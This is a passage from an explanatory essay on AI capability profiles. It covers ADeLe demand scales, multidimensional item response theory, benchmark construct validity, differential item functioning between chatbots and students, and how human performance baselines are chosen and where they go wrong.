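The comparison with the single difficulty rating is perhaps the most informative. On unseen benchmarks, using 18 scales instead of that rating raised the AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.75, and the single rating was slightly better for the two largest DeepSeek models. A forest with six inputs came close to the full version, with AUROCs of 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74. Its inputs were the chance of a wrong guess and the demands for logic, abstraction, formal science, picking out relevant information and knowing the limits of one's knowledge.

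The other scales may still be useful. Social ability contributed least to the predictions, but few items required much of it. The most useful scales also differed between model families. However, the predictive results on these 20 benchmarks alone are not enough to justify 18 separate scores.

Zhou and colleagues think the predictions would improve with more varied items. Withholding a benchmark sometimes removes nearly all the examples of a particular combination of demands. The strongest models also failed so few items that the forest had little data on their limits. The items are text questions with answers that a computer can check. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a review by one of ADeLe's secondary authors, raises the question of why systems that handle advanced mathematics can struggle with a long game such as Pokémon. The current items include few tasks that would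 help answer it.

### When a strength can make up for a weakness

Predicting success directly from a profile requires a rule for combining the abilities. For example, Zhou and colleagues predict that a model with ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will fail an item that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. This prediction assumes that the model's surplus on the third ability can't make up for its shortfall on the second.

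Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, call abilities compensatory when a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. For example, a person can recognise a friend by face or by voice, so good hearing can make up for poor sight. Abilities are non-compensatory when this isn't possible. A student needs both Spanish and mathematics to solve a calculus problem written in Spanish, so fluency in Spanish can't make up for not knowing how to integrate.

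The simplest compensatory model adds the gaps between ability and demand, while the simplest non-compensatory model multiplies separate chances of success:

compensatory: P(correct) = logistic(gap₁ + gap₂)

non-compensatory: P(correct) = logistic(gap₁) × logistic(gap₂)

Suppose an item demands level 2 in both Spanish and mathematics. One student has level 4 in Spanish and level 0 in mathematics, so the gaps are 2 and −2. Another has level 2 in both, so both gaps are 0. The compensatory model gives each student a 50% chance of answering correctly. The non-compensatory model gives the first student a chance of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%, and the second 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

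In Zhou and colleagues' example, the gaps are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which separately give chances of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. The overall prediction depends almost entirely on the rule for combining them.

| Rule | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| Add the gaps, then apply the logistic function | 98% |
| Average the four chances | 67% |
| Take their geometric mean | 52% |
| Take the lowest | 12% |
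| Multiply them | 7% |

Only the last two rules clearly predict failure. But multiplying the chances works badly with many scales, because 18 chances of 95% each multiply to only about 40%.

Zhou and colleagues predicted success from the ability levels of the 15 models, using the generalised mean with different values of p and including the chance of guessing correctly as a nineteenth number. The average AUROC was 0.74 with the plain average (p = 1), 0.76 with p = 0.25, and 0.74 with the geometric mean (p = 0). The best of these, p = 0.25, penalises weaknesses more than a plain average does, but the differences are too small to show how much AI models' abilities compensate for one another.

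These figures test the profiles most directly, since they use the ability levels themselves. They are clearly lower than the random forest's 0.84 on familiar tasks. One reason may be that a mean over so many scales hides a single weakness. If a model has a 95% chance on 17 scales and a 12% chance on the remaining one, the geometric mean is still 85%.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the random forest with logistic regression, which adds up the demands with a fixed weight for each, so a low demand on one scale can always offset a high demand on another. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.80 on familiar tasks and from 0.75 to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks. For o1 on unseen benchmarks, it fell from 0.71 to 0.61. The random forest can represent a rule such as "fail if the demand for logic is above 4, whatever the other demands are", and its advantage is some evidence that such rules matter. But it can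 also represent other nonlinear relationships, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from these rules.

### Estimating abilities from many models' answers

ADeLe depends on a rater's judgement of how hard an item is. Multidimensional item response theory instead estimates difficulty from test-takers' answers. It extends the Rasch formula by giving each test-taker several abilities, and many versions use a table, called a Q-matrix, that records which abilities each item requires. A small Q-matrix might look like this.

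| Item | Algebra | Geometry | Multi-step problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve 3x + 2 = 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the area of a circle with a radius of 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Find the sides of a rectangle from its area and perimeter | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the table, we can learn from items that need several abilities. If a model fails to find the sides of the rectangle, it could be weak in any of the three. But if it usually succeeds on items that need only algebra or only geometry, the weakness is probably in multi-step problem solving. A computer makes such inferences for all the models and items at once, by searching for the model abilities and item difficulties that best account for the answers.

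Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, used this approach to estimate 35 mathematical abilities for 41 language models. Some abilities are areas of knowledge, such as parts of algebra and geometry, and others are ways of using that knowledge, such as critical reasoning. A language model listed the abilities needed for each item and grouped them, and experts revised the grouping. The language model then filled in the Q-matrix, and experts checked a random 10%.

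The items came from the mathematics sections of MMLU and of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of it, and from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. For each item and each ability, the method calculates

x = q × (ability − difficulty) × discrimination

Here q is the 1 or 0 from the Q-matrix. Ability and difficulty run from 0 to 1, and discrimination measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose an item needs algebra and multi-step problem solving, with difficulties of 0.5 and 0.7 and a discrimination of 1. A model with abilities of 0.8 and 0.6 gets 0.3 for algebra and −0.1 for problem solving. It gets 0 for geometry, regardless of its ability there.

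A small neural network turns the 35 values of x into a predicted chance of success. Zhang and colleagues allowed no negative weights in the network, so a higher ability can never lower the predicted chance. This constraint doesn't determine whether a surplus in algebra can make up for a shortfall in problem solving, so the network learns that from the answers.

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether each estimated ability correlated with the models' accuracy on the items that required it. For 18 of the 35 abilities, the correlation was above 0.7 on at least two of the three benchmarks. This is a weak test because the estimates came from the models' answers to those same items. The abilities with low correlations generally had fewer than ten items, so a profile with 35 scores needs many more items than these benchmarks provide.

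A better test is whether two benchmarks give similar estimates of the same ability. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten items in each of the three benchmarks, 14 had correlations above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.66. Some of this agreement would arise even if the 35 abilities weren't distinct, because a generally strong model would tend to rank high on all of them.

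The estimates also predicted answers to new items. When Zhang and colleagues withheld a tenth of the items in a benchmark, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.89. When they estimated abilities on one benchmark and predicted answers on another, the AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. Using separate lists of abilities for other subjects, they got AUROCs of 0.79 for physics, 0.77 for chemistry and 0.78 for computer science.

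These figures look similar to ADeLe's, but Zhang and colleagues compared them only with very weak baselines: random guessing, the model's average accuracy, and ordinary item response theory with a single ability. They gave every new item the same default difficulty in the item response baseline, so, like average accuracy, it predicted the same chance of success on every item and could only score 0.5.

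A stronger baseline would use the Q-matrix with the average abilities of all 41 models. If items that need calculus are harder for every model, that baseline might do nearly as well as the individual profiles. Without that comparison, the results show that knowing which abilities an item needs helps predict success, but not how much knowing a particular model's strengths and weaknesses adds.

The Q-matrix records whether an item needs algebra, but not how much. An easy equation and a hard one that need the same abilities therefore get the same default difficulty, and the same prediction, if no model has tried them yet. ADeLe can give them different demand levels before any model tries them. Its ability levels also stay the same when new models come out, whereas in multidimensional item response theory, every model's estimates can change when someone adds new models and repeats the analysis.

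## Why domain boundaries are hard to draw

ADeLe and multidimensional item response theory both start from a predefined list of abilities. If the list puts the boundary between two abilities in the wrong place, scoring each one carefully won't correct the error. These errors often come from the names of the tests.

### Tests that miss their label

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) uses mathematics as an example. An evaluator can directly measure how many textbook linear algebra questions a model answers correctly, but has to infer an abstract ability like "mathematical reasoning" from such results. The model might do well for other reasons, such as having seen many of the questions before. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, roughly half of language-model benchmarks test something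 abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and uncontested definition of it.

The ADeLe Team used the items' demand ratings to check whether 14 benchmarks measure the abilities their designers claimed to measure.

An item can require an ability without measuring it well. If every item in a test requires level 3 logic, the test can separate models far above that level from models far below it, but it can't rank the models within either group. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for tests whose items cover a wide range of demand levels on the abilities the test is meant to measure (sensitivity) and place little demand on anything else (specificity).

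Each benchmark in the audit has a percentage, and the published figures fit this formula:

validity = abilities both claimed and measured / abilities claimed, measured or both

| Benchmark | Abilities claimed, measured or both | Abilities both claimed and measured | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Omni-Math | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| ChemLLMBench | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 6 | 1 | 17% |
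| Math | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Nine others | 2 to 6 | 0 | 0% |

The formula penalises a benchmark both for missing abilities its designers claim to measure and for measuring extra ones. A benchmark gets 20% if its designers claim one ability but it also measures four others, or if they claim five but it measures only one of them.

The nine benchmarks at 0% include questions from the SAT and the LSAT, American admission tests for college and law school. Another of the nine is a set of civil service exam questions that is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but the ADeLe Team found that it measures knowledge of applied and social sciences instead. A benchmark called "Reasoning" was designed to measure logic and spatial reasoning, but its items measure abstraction and the ability to pick out relevant information.

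Items in a benchmark that scores 0% can still need the claimed ability. Zhou and colleagues describe the civil service questions as needing considerable competence in almost everything on their list, so a wrong answer is poor evidence of weak logic. The percentages are also rough, because they depend on GPT-4o's ratings and on how wide a range of levels counts as measuring an ability. With so few abilities per benchmark, one changed verdict can change the result a lot. SciBench would drop from 40% to 20% if it had one match instead of two.

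Mislabelled tests can badly distort a profile. The ADeLe Team reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the second is much more demanding. If an evaluator fills the reasoning domain with whatever tests have "reasoning" in their names, the score will depend mostly on which tests were available.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by ignoring the labels and sorting individual items by their demand ratings, as ADeLe does. They can also use the ratings to check whether a benchmark lacks easy or hard items, and add some before running it.

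### Items that belong to two domains

Sorting items doesn't settle where to put one that needs two abilities, such as the puzzle about drug doses that requires both reasoning and medical knowledge. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark built from tasks that combine abilities, handles this by giving each item one of seven primary categories, such as quantitative reasoning or world knowledge, and secondary tags for the other abilities it needs. The dose puzzle could go under quantitative reasoning with a tag for world knowledge. Each item then counts once, and readers can examine the tagged items separately to see whether a lack of medical knowledge caused the failures. But someone still has to choose the primary category, and that choice determines which score falls when a model fails.

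*Benchmark Profiling* (2025) defends some overlap. Its ten abilities are adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which treats human abilities as correlated but separable, and people routinely use several at once. Some overlap also helps show which mixtures of skills a benchmark rewards. This seems right for partial overlap, since two domains can share some items and still be worth distinguishing if each also has items that the other doesn't. But if they share nearly all their items, a reader will mistake one weakness for two.

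### Human limits and machine limits

Even a cleanly measured domain may be the wrong one for a machine. Most lists of domains come from research on people, and some of the entries describe limits of the human brain. Someone who hears a string of digits has to remember it, and most people lose track well before ten. A language model can refer back to every digit as long as the string is in its input, which is presumably why Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes with strings of up to 1,600 characters. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues, whose working memory tests go well beyond recognising strings, gave GPT-5 only 4 points out of 10. "Working memory" names a fairly coherent ability in people, but it may cover several abilities with little in common in a model.

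Zhou and colleagues left working memory and processing speed out of ADeLe because they don't consider either concept very informative about AI. Jonathan Prunty co-wrote the ADeLe paper, but the 18 capacities that Prunty and colleagues later chose for workplace tasks include working memory. Perhaps the lists differ because one meant for describing jobs has to cover what the jobs demand of people.

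Abilities that go together in people may also be separate in models, or the reverse. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) examined models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and found that abilities psychologists regard as similar, such as reasoning about a text and common-sense reasoning, didn't necessarily go together. Krakauer found a mean correlation of 0.82 between benchmarks, and his first component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the 40% to 60% that psychologists usually attribute to general intelligence in people. Such figures depend heavily on which models are in the sample, but they are still a reason not to assume that a boundary between human abilities also exists in models.

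*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a similar example from survey research, in which language models answered questionnaires as invented people and tended to merge scales that real respondents keep apart. A model told to play someone hardworking, for instance, gave favourable answers on two separate scales of job performance. This is evidence about role-play, not ability, but it shows that a well-established distinction between two human categories can disappear in models' answers.

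### Testing whether an item means the same thing

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object to human categories with an analogy in *Position*. A heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot is dead. They think that human tests of intelligence or personality may produce equally misleading numbers for language models.

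Psychologists have a way to check. Measurement invariance holds when an item tests the same thing in two groups. More precisely, test-takers with the same level of the ability must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

F(X | ability = y, group = g) = F(X | ability = y)

A test item is invariant if people of equal ability have the same probability distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a mathematics test has a long word problem in English. Pupils who are still learning English may fail it more often than native speakers who are equally good at mathematics. The item is then not invariant, and it is partly a test of English.

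Sühr and colleagues tested a personality questionnaire item on whether the test-taker "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so this trait explained 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. When the researchers gave the questionnaire 100 times to a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6%. The item's loading on neuroticism was almost as high, at 0.24.

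The result casts doubt on using that questionnaire for GPT-4, but it comes from only one item and an old model. A hundred runs of the same model also aren't much like a hundred people. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those out. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes similar problems that other researchers have found with personality tests. For example, models often agree with both a statement and its opposite.

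Invariance can also fail between two models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had language models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire on behalf of particular people. When the models had only the people's demographic details, 16 to 22 items loaded differently in any two models. Sühr and colleagues expect the same with ability tests, because developers train their models on different data. If one developer trains a model heavily on legal questions, its law score may reflect that training, while another model's score reflects more general skill.

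### Where chatbots and students diverge

An item shows differential item functioning, meaning it isn't invariant, when test-takers from different groups have the same overall ability but different chances of answering it correctly. A large gap in raw scores isn't enough to establish this. In *The Shared Word* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the Dutch word puzzles that all three human attempts had missed, but the model may simply be better at these puzzles. To detect differential item functioning, a researcher has to compare people and models with similar results on the rest of the test.

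Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, made this comparison on two tests of ability. One was a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken, and the other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with more than 4,800 test-takers. The researchers gave both tests 20 times to each of six chatbots, an older and a newer one from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each item, they fitted this equation:

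log-odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁ × rest score + b₂ × group + b₃ × rest score × group

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The rest score is the number of right answers on the other items, and the group is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, only ability matters and the item works the same way for both groups. If b₂ isn't zero, one group has an advantage at the same rest score. If b₃ isn't zero, the size of that advantage changes with ability, and its direction may too.

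Ten of the 22 chemistry items and ten of the 40 exam items functioned differently. Two chemistry specialists then found a pattern in the chemistry items. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of these items.

| What the item requires | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what happens to the particles when salt dissolves | 56.3% | 86.5% |
| Tracking concentration through several changes to a solution | 42.9% | 91.7% |
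| Applying the conservation of matter to a whole experiment | 48.4% | 97.9% |
| Working out which substance gains or loses electrons | 37.4% | 80.2% |
| Interpreting pictures or symbols for a solution (first item) | 91.8% | 47.9% |
| Interpreting pictures or symbols for a solution (second item) | 96.8% | 66.7% |
| Converting a gas volume to a mass in several steps | 82.7% | 45.8% |
| Seeing what "measured under the same conditions" implies | 78.3% | 36.5% |

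The chatbots did well on items where a formal rule gives the answer, even when the item included a trap based on a common student misconception. They did badly where they had to interpret a picture, notice what a phrase implied or carry out a long calculation without a mistake. The two groups had similar averages over all 22 items, about 71% for the students and 76% for the chatbots.

To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. On the entrance exam, the method never flagged an item. On the chemistry test, it wrongly flagged three items fairly often, including one of the ten, and all three barely distinguished strong students from weak ones. The study has other limits. The 120 sets of chatbot answers come from only six models, the older and newer models performed very differently, and the newer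 ones may have seen the questions in training.

The method also assumes that each test measures a single ability. Zeinfeld and colleagues note that some of their results might arise because the chemistry test measures several. "Chemistry" may be a good single domain for students, most of whom can read a diagram, but a chatbot's profile may need separate scores for chemical rules and for reading diagrams.

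### Judging what a system does

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* has a fairly good answer to the complaint about human categories. It concedes that some human abilities may not matter for machines, and that machines probably have cognitive processes that people lack, but it defines faculties by what a system accomplishes, not how. If a person and a model can both remember a name from an hour ago, they both have that ability, whatever happens inside them, and a buyer who needs it has no reason to ask for more.

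Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against an "ascription fallacy", in which someone sees a machine match human performance and concludes that it works as a human mind does. Their main example is Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. It predicts human choices well, and its developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. On one well-known task, Da Pelo and colleagues found that other models, whose only exposure to the task was text about it, could match human choices about as closely as Centaur did. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that Centaur thinks like a person.

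Strictly, this is no objection to a profile that reports only performance, but readers want to generalise from the results to tasks that weren't tested. When a student passes a chemistry test, we expect them to cope with a simple diagram that wasn't on it, because we know roughly how students learn chemistry. We know much less about how well a model's success on one task predicts its success on another. DeepMind's approach can therefore work only if the tests in each domain are varied enough to make up for this lack of knowledge. DeepMind asks for such variety, and also wants companies to test a system on the actual work before they deploy it.

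Sühr and colleagues would rather start again with categories made for machines. Researchers can run experiments on a model that they can't run on a person, such as changing its training data and checking whether a score changes as their theory predicts. These experiments could eventually produce better boundaries than psychology has. But Sühr and colleagues don't propose a list of categories, and they admit that basic questions remain open, such as whether one model counts as an individual or a population, and what a representative sample of models would be when thousands derive from a few originals. Machine-specific categories might also be hard for non-specialists to understand. For now, human categories look more useful when accompanied by evidence about where they fail.

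### How finely to divide

A capability profile could divide chemistry into two domains, five, or 22. Schools face a similar choice when they design report cards. Mother Jones, drawing on a Washington Post article, describes report cards in Washington, D.C., that assessed first-graders in 86 categories, including their ability to choose high-quality health products. Ten of the categories covered reading, with separate ones for retelling stories and sounding out new words. According to the article, a teacher can judge whether a child reads at the expected level, but can't make so many fine distinctions for a whole class four times a year. Nearby Montgomery County used only four broad codes, including ES for exceptional work, and these baffled parents.

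Broad domains hide failures. The chatbots' 76% in chemistry gives no hint that they missed more than half of some items that most students got right. Narrow domains would reveal this, but each would have fewer items and a noisier score. The usual measure of the noise is the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the long-run rate it estimates:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

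Suppose a model would get 70% of items right in the long run. On a 100-item test, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. If an evaluator splits the test into ten domains of ten items, the standard error for each domain is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or 14.5 points, which is √10 (about 3.2) times as large.

| Domains | Items in each | Standard error of each score | Approximate 95% margin |
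|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.6 points | ±9 points |
| 2 | 50 | 6.5 points | ±13 points |
| 5 | 20 | 10.2 points | ±20 points |
| 10 | 10 | 14.5 points | ±28 points |
| 20 | 5 | 20.5 points | ±40 points |

Comparing domains is harder still, because both scores are noisy. The standard error of the difference between two ten-item scores is 14.5 × √2, or 20.5 points, so two domains would have to differ by about 40 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Chance alone produces even larger gaps between a model's best and worst domains. If its long-run rate were exactly 70% in all ten domains, its best score would still be about 43 points above its worst, on average.

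An evaluator can make scores more precise by adding items, but ten domains would need 100 each, or 1,000 in total, to match the original 4.6 points. Letting the same item count towards several scores, as ADeLe does, requires fewer items, but the scores then share some of their errors. An evaluator can also arrange domains in a hierarchy. *GIM* divides its seven categories into 18 narrower ones, with quantitative reasoning split into calculation, word problems and data analysis. An evaluator could always report the seven broad scores and add a narrower one only when it is based on enough items. The number needed depends on the decision. Ten items are enough to show that a model can't read diagrams at all, but too few to choose between two models that read them fairly well.

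### Who decides what counts

Data cannot determine how much a domain should matter. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. In a plain average over questions, a gain of one percentage point in law therefore raises the score as much as a gain of 5.8 points in chemistry.

Choosing the weights deliberately makes the judgement behind them visible, but they still depend on it. Hendrycks and colleagues give one point out of 100 for "pointer fluency", the speed and accuracy with which a model moves something like a computer mouse, and one point for planning. An employer who wants an assistant to run a project would value planning more. The equal weights are a convention rather than a measurement, though a reasonable one for comparing a model with a whole human mind.

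Where the boundaries fall can also change which model ranks first. Suppose one developer's model scores 80 in coding and 60 in mathematics, while a rival's scores 65 and 80. The rival's model leads on average, 72.5 to 70. If the developer splits coding into writing programs and fixing them, and each model keeps its coding score in both, the developer's model leads 73.3 to 70.

No published study seems to have found a developer drawing domain boundaries to favour its own models, but a company could do so unintentionally, because people naturally make finer distinctions in the subjects they know best. An evaluator can reduce this bias by fixing the list of domains before testing any models and by publishing the separate scores, so that readers can apply their own weights. However, readers can't apply weights to abilities that the evaluator didn't think worth testing, which might include social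 ability.

### Judging a list by its predictions

The ADeLe Team would settle all these disputes by checking how well a list of domains predicts models' results on new tasks. Researchers would keep the domains that help with the predictions and could drop the others. In the team's experience, the initial choice of list matters little as long as researchers do this check. Under this test, it doesn't matter whether a category came from human psychology or whether its name sounds right.

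How well a list of domains predicts model performance is a much better standard than intuition, and a list can fail it. Prediction also exposes bad boundaries. If "chemistry" combines questions about rules with questions about diagrams, predictions for the diagram questions will be poor until someone separates the two.

Different lists of dimensions can predict results about equally well. The six-input version of ADeLe did nearly as well as the full one, and so did an 11-input version in which Zhou and colleagues merged related scales. One could defend the six-input version for a short profile or the full version for diagnosing failures, and the difference in predictive performance is too small to settle the choice.

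How useful a domain appears also depends on which results researchers try to predict. Social ability added little to ADeLe's predictions, but it would presumably matter a great deal if the new tasks were conversations with angry customers. Choosing the tasks involves the same judgement about what matters as choosing the domains.

The ADeLe Team suggests selecting the dimensions most relevant to a particular model and set of tasks. Taken literally, this could give two models different lists, each the best for predicting that model's results, and leave a buyer with no common domains on which to compare them. A shared list may be better for a published profile, even if it predicts each model's results slightly less well.

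## Setting the scales by human performance

An ability level of 4.3 means little to most readers until they know how people score on the same scale. Developers and journalists often call a result "human level", but people differ so much that the phrase can fit almost any score. It may refer to the median adult, a trained expert, the best person tested, or a team whose members pool their answers.

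### Which people?

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, has collected human scores that researchers reported for common benchmarks. The table lists some of these scores. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA's questions, and MATH consists of competition problems.

| Benchmark | Who took it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Crowd workers recruited online | 34.5% |
| MMLU | Experts (an estimate by the benchmark's designers) | 89.8% |
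| GPQA Diamond | People with or working on a PhD in another subject | 21.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | People with or working on a PhD in the subject | 81.2% |
| MATH | One computer science PhD student | 40% |
| MATH | One three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 90% |
| FrontierMath | Several teams, counted together | 35% |

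A model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond is far above the non-experts and between the two groups of experts. The expert groups have similar qualifications, but their scores differ by more than 11 points, so even "PhD-level expert" is an imprecise reference point. The best models now score about 95%, above both groups. The non-experts scored below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because the designers had selected questions that non-experts got wrong.

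The Lab also placed groups of people on Ho and colleagues' capability scale by treating each group as another model. In this version of the data, the average person scored 0.55, a skilled generalist 1.54, an expert in the relevant field 2.54, a committee of such experts 2.97, and a top performer 4.53. GPT-5 scored 2.81, between an individual expert and a committee. By the same estimates, the leading models passed the average person in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024, and individual experts in 2025.

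To get this sensible order, the Lab had to leave out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense and simple puzzles. With all 38, the average person came out above the experts. Crowd workers had mostly taken tests that are easy for people and hard for models, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. Most groups also had only two to four scores. A profile avoids part of the problem by comparing people and models within one domain at a time, but it needs human results in every domain.

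Pooling people's answers can greatly raise the human baseline. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a contest to solve the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, concludes from a human study that people with no training can solve every task, so the leaderboard lists a human score of 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calls this score misleading and argues that the benchmark's own technical paper implies about 53%.

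Both figures could be correct. Suppose ten people each solve 53% of the tasks, and their successes are independent. The chance that at least one of them solves a given task is 1 − 0.47¹⁰, or more than 99.9%. Real people tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so pooling helps less than it does in this example. But a panel can still get nearly everything right when a typical member gets about half. A model that scores 80% would be well above the typical member but well below the panel.

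A "best human" baseline has a similar weakness, because it depends on how many people took part. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task. It recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and had at least two attempt each task. On average, the best of n people drawn at random from a group outranks n/(n + 1) of that group. The better of two experts is therefore at about the 67th percentile of experts, and the best of nine at the 90th.

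*TasteVal* makes the conditions unusually equal for people and AI systems. Both had the same computing budget and time limit, and the same AI model wrote the code for both. The people couldn't use AI to design the experiments or interpret the results.

Comparisons with the median person are easier to reproduce, but they do not show how a model compares with highly skilled people. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. That is strong evidence that it was more efficient than an ordinary player, but many skilled players may have been more efficient still.

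### Faults in the human baselines

Even a well-chosen comparison group can produce a poor baseline. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines used in AI evaluations. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, summarises the faults they found as small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different test items for people and models, and results reported with no indication of uncertainty. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, Wei and colleagues concluded that existing baselines were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support comparisons between people and AI. They also published a checklist for better baselines.

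The Lab's own collection has examples of most of these faults. Its human score of 100% on VPCT, a set of simple visual puzzles, comes from three volunteers. Its human score of 83.7% on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, comes from nine people. If individual scores on SimpleBench have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of a nine-person average is 15/√9, or 5 points. A model would then have to score about 10 points above or below the average before anyone could be confident of a difference.

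Because the Lab had no separate human scores for the hardest problems in MATH, it used people's scores on problems of all levels. The medallist and the PhD student would probably have done worse on the hardest problems alone, so the comparison overstates human performance.

Effort matters too. The crowd workers' 34.5% on MMLU is less than ten points above the 25% that guessing would produce. If everyone answered when they knew and guessed when they didn't, they knew the answers to about 13% of the questions:

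0.13 + 0.25 × 0.87 ≈ 0.35

But some workers may have hurried through questions they could have answered. The score alone doesn't show whether they lacked the knowledge or were bored, so a developer learns little about the model's ability or people's when the model outscores workers who weren't trying.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, would make such faults easier to spot. Developers who follow it report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their working conditions and their scores, along with any important difference between the human test and the AI test. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. Readers can then give a weak baseline less weight, though the reporting doesn't improve the baseline itself.

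### DeepMind's percentile in each domain

Google DeepMind would avoid most of these faults by collecting new human data for every domain. Under the protocol in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, evaluators test an AI system on private tasks for each of the ten faculties, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people. The people get the same instructions, worked examples (if any), response format and tools as the system. Evaluators then score every person and the system on each faculty. The system's result on each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms.

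The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly equivalent to an American high school diploma. DeepMind wants to include the full range of human ability, but it also wants the results to be relevant to practical work, which often requires knowledge people gain in school.

The education requirement can change a percentile substantially. Suppose a system outperforms 70% of all adults, and 40% of adults lack an upper secondary education. If the system outperforms 90% of that group, then it outperforms only

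(0.70 − 0.40 × 0.90) / 0.60 = 0.57

or 57% of the adults who remain. The system's answers are the same in both cases. A published profile should therefore state the comparison group next to the percentiles.

DeepMind describes several patterns that a profile might show. For example, a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings.

Few people would meet the standard of being above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, as is typical of mental tests, and the scores followed a normal distribution, one in 11 would. A system could therefore fall short of this standard while having a more even profile than most of the people in the sample.

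For the top of the scale, DeepMind uses the 99th percentile of human performance on all ten faculties. Requiring a system to outscore everyone in the sample would be somewhat more demanding, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to calculate. The maximum depends on a single person, whereas ten people in a sample of 1,000 score above the 99th percentile. DeepMind adds that a practical sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability, so even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny.

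Evaluators would also have to report the uncertainty of each percentile. Some of it comes from the tasks, which may be badly worded, too similar to each other or poor measures of the faculty. The rest comes from the system, which may give different answers when it repeats a task. Small changes in the score change the percentile most near the middle, where people's scores are closest together. If people's scores have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15, a system that drops 3 points from the median falls to the 42nd percentile. The same drop from the 99th percentile lowers it only to the 98th.

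DeepMind took a step towards carrying out the protocol by launching a contest alongside *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, with $200,000 in prizes. Contestants on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, had a month in spring 2026 to design tests for five faculties that lack good ones, including executive functions. No one seems to have published a profile of human percentiles from the protocol yet.

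DeepMind's closest work is a test of tasks that most people can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when success required right answers every time, across repeated attempts and four closely related versions of a task. These tasks can reveal that a model lacks an ability most people have, but not whether it is at the 60th percentile or the 99th, since people at both levels would find nearly all of them easy.

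### Levels as shares of the world's population

Romero and colleagues want to compare AI with everyone alive, and to do it without testing a new sample of people. They start with ADeLe's demand levels and give each one a meaning in terms of the world's population:

p = B^(−L)

Here p is the share of people who would succeed on an item, L is the item's level and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, one person in 10 would succeed at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3. Zhou and colleagues intended roughly this pattern when they wrote the rubrics. If it holds on every scale, success at level 3 in logic is as rare among people as success at level 3 in natural science, so a reader can compare the two.

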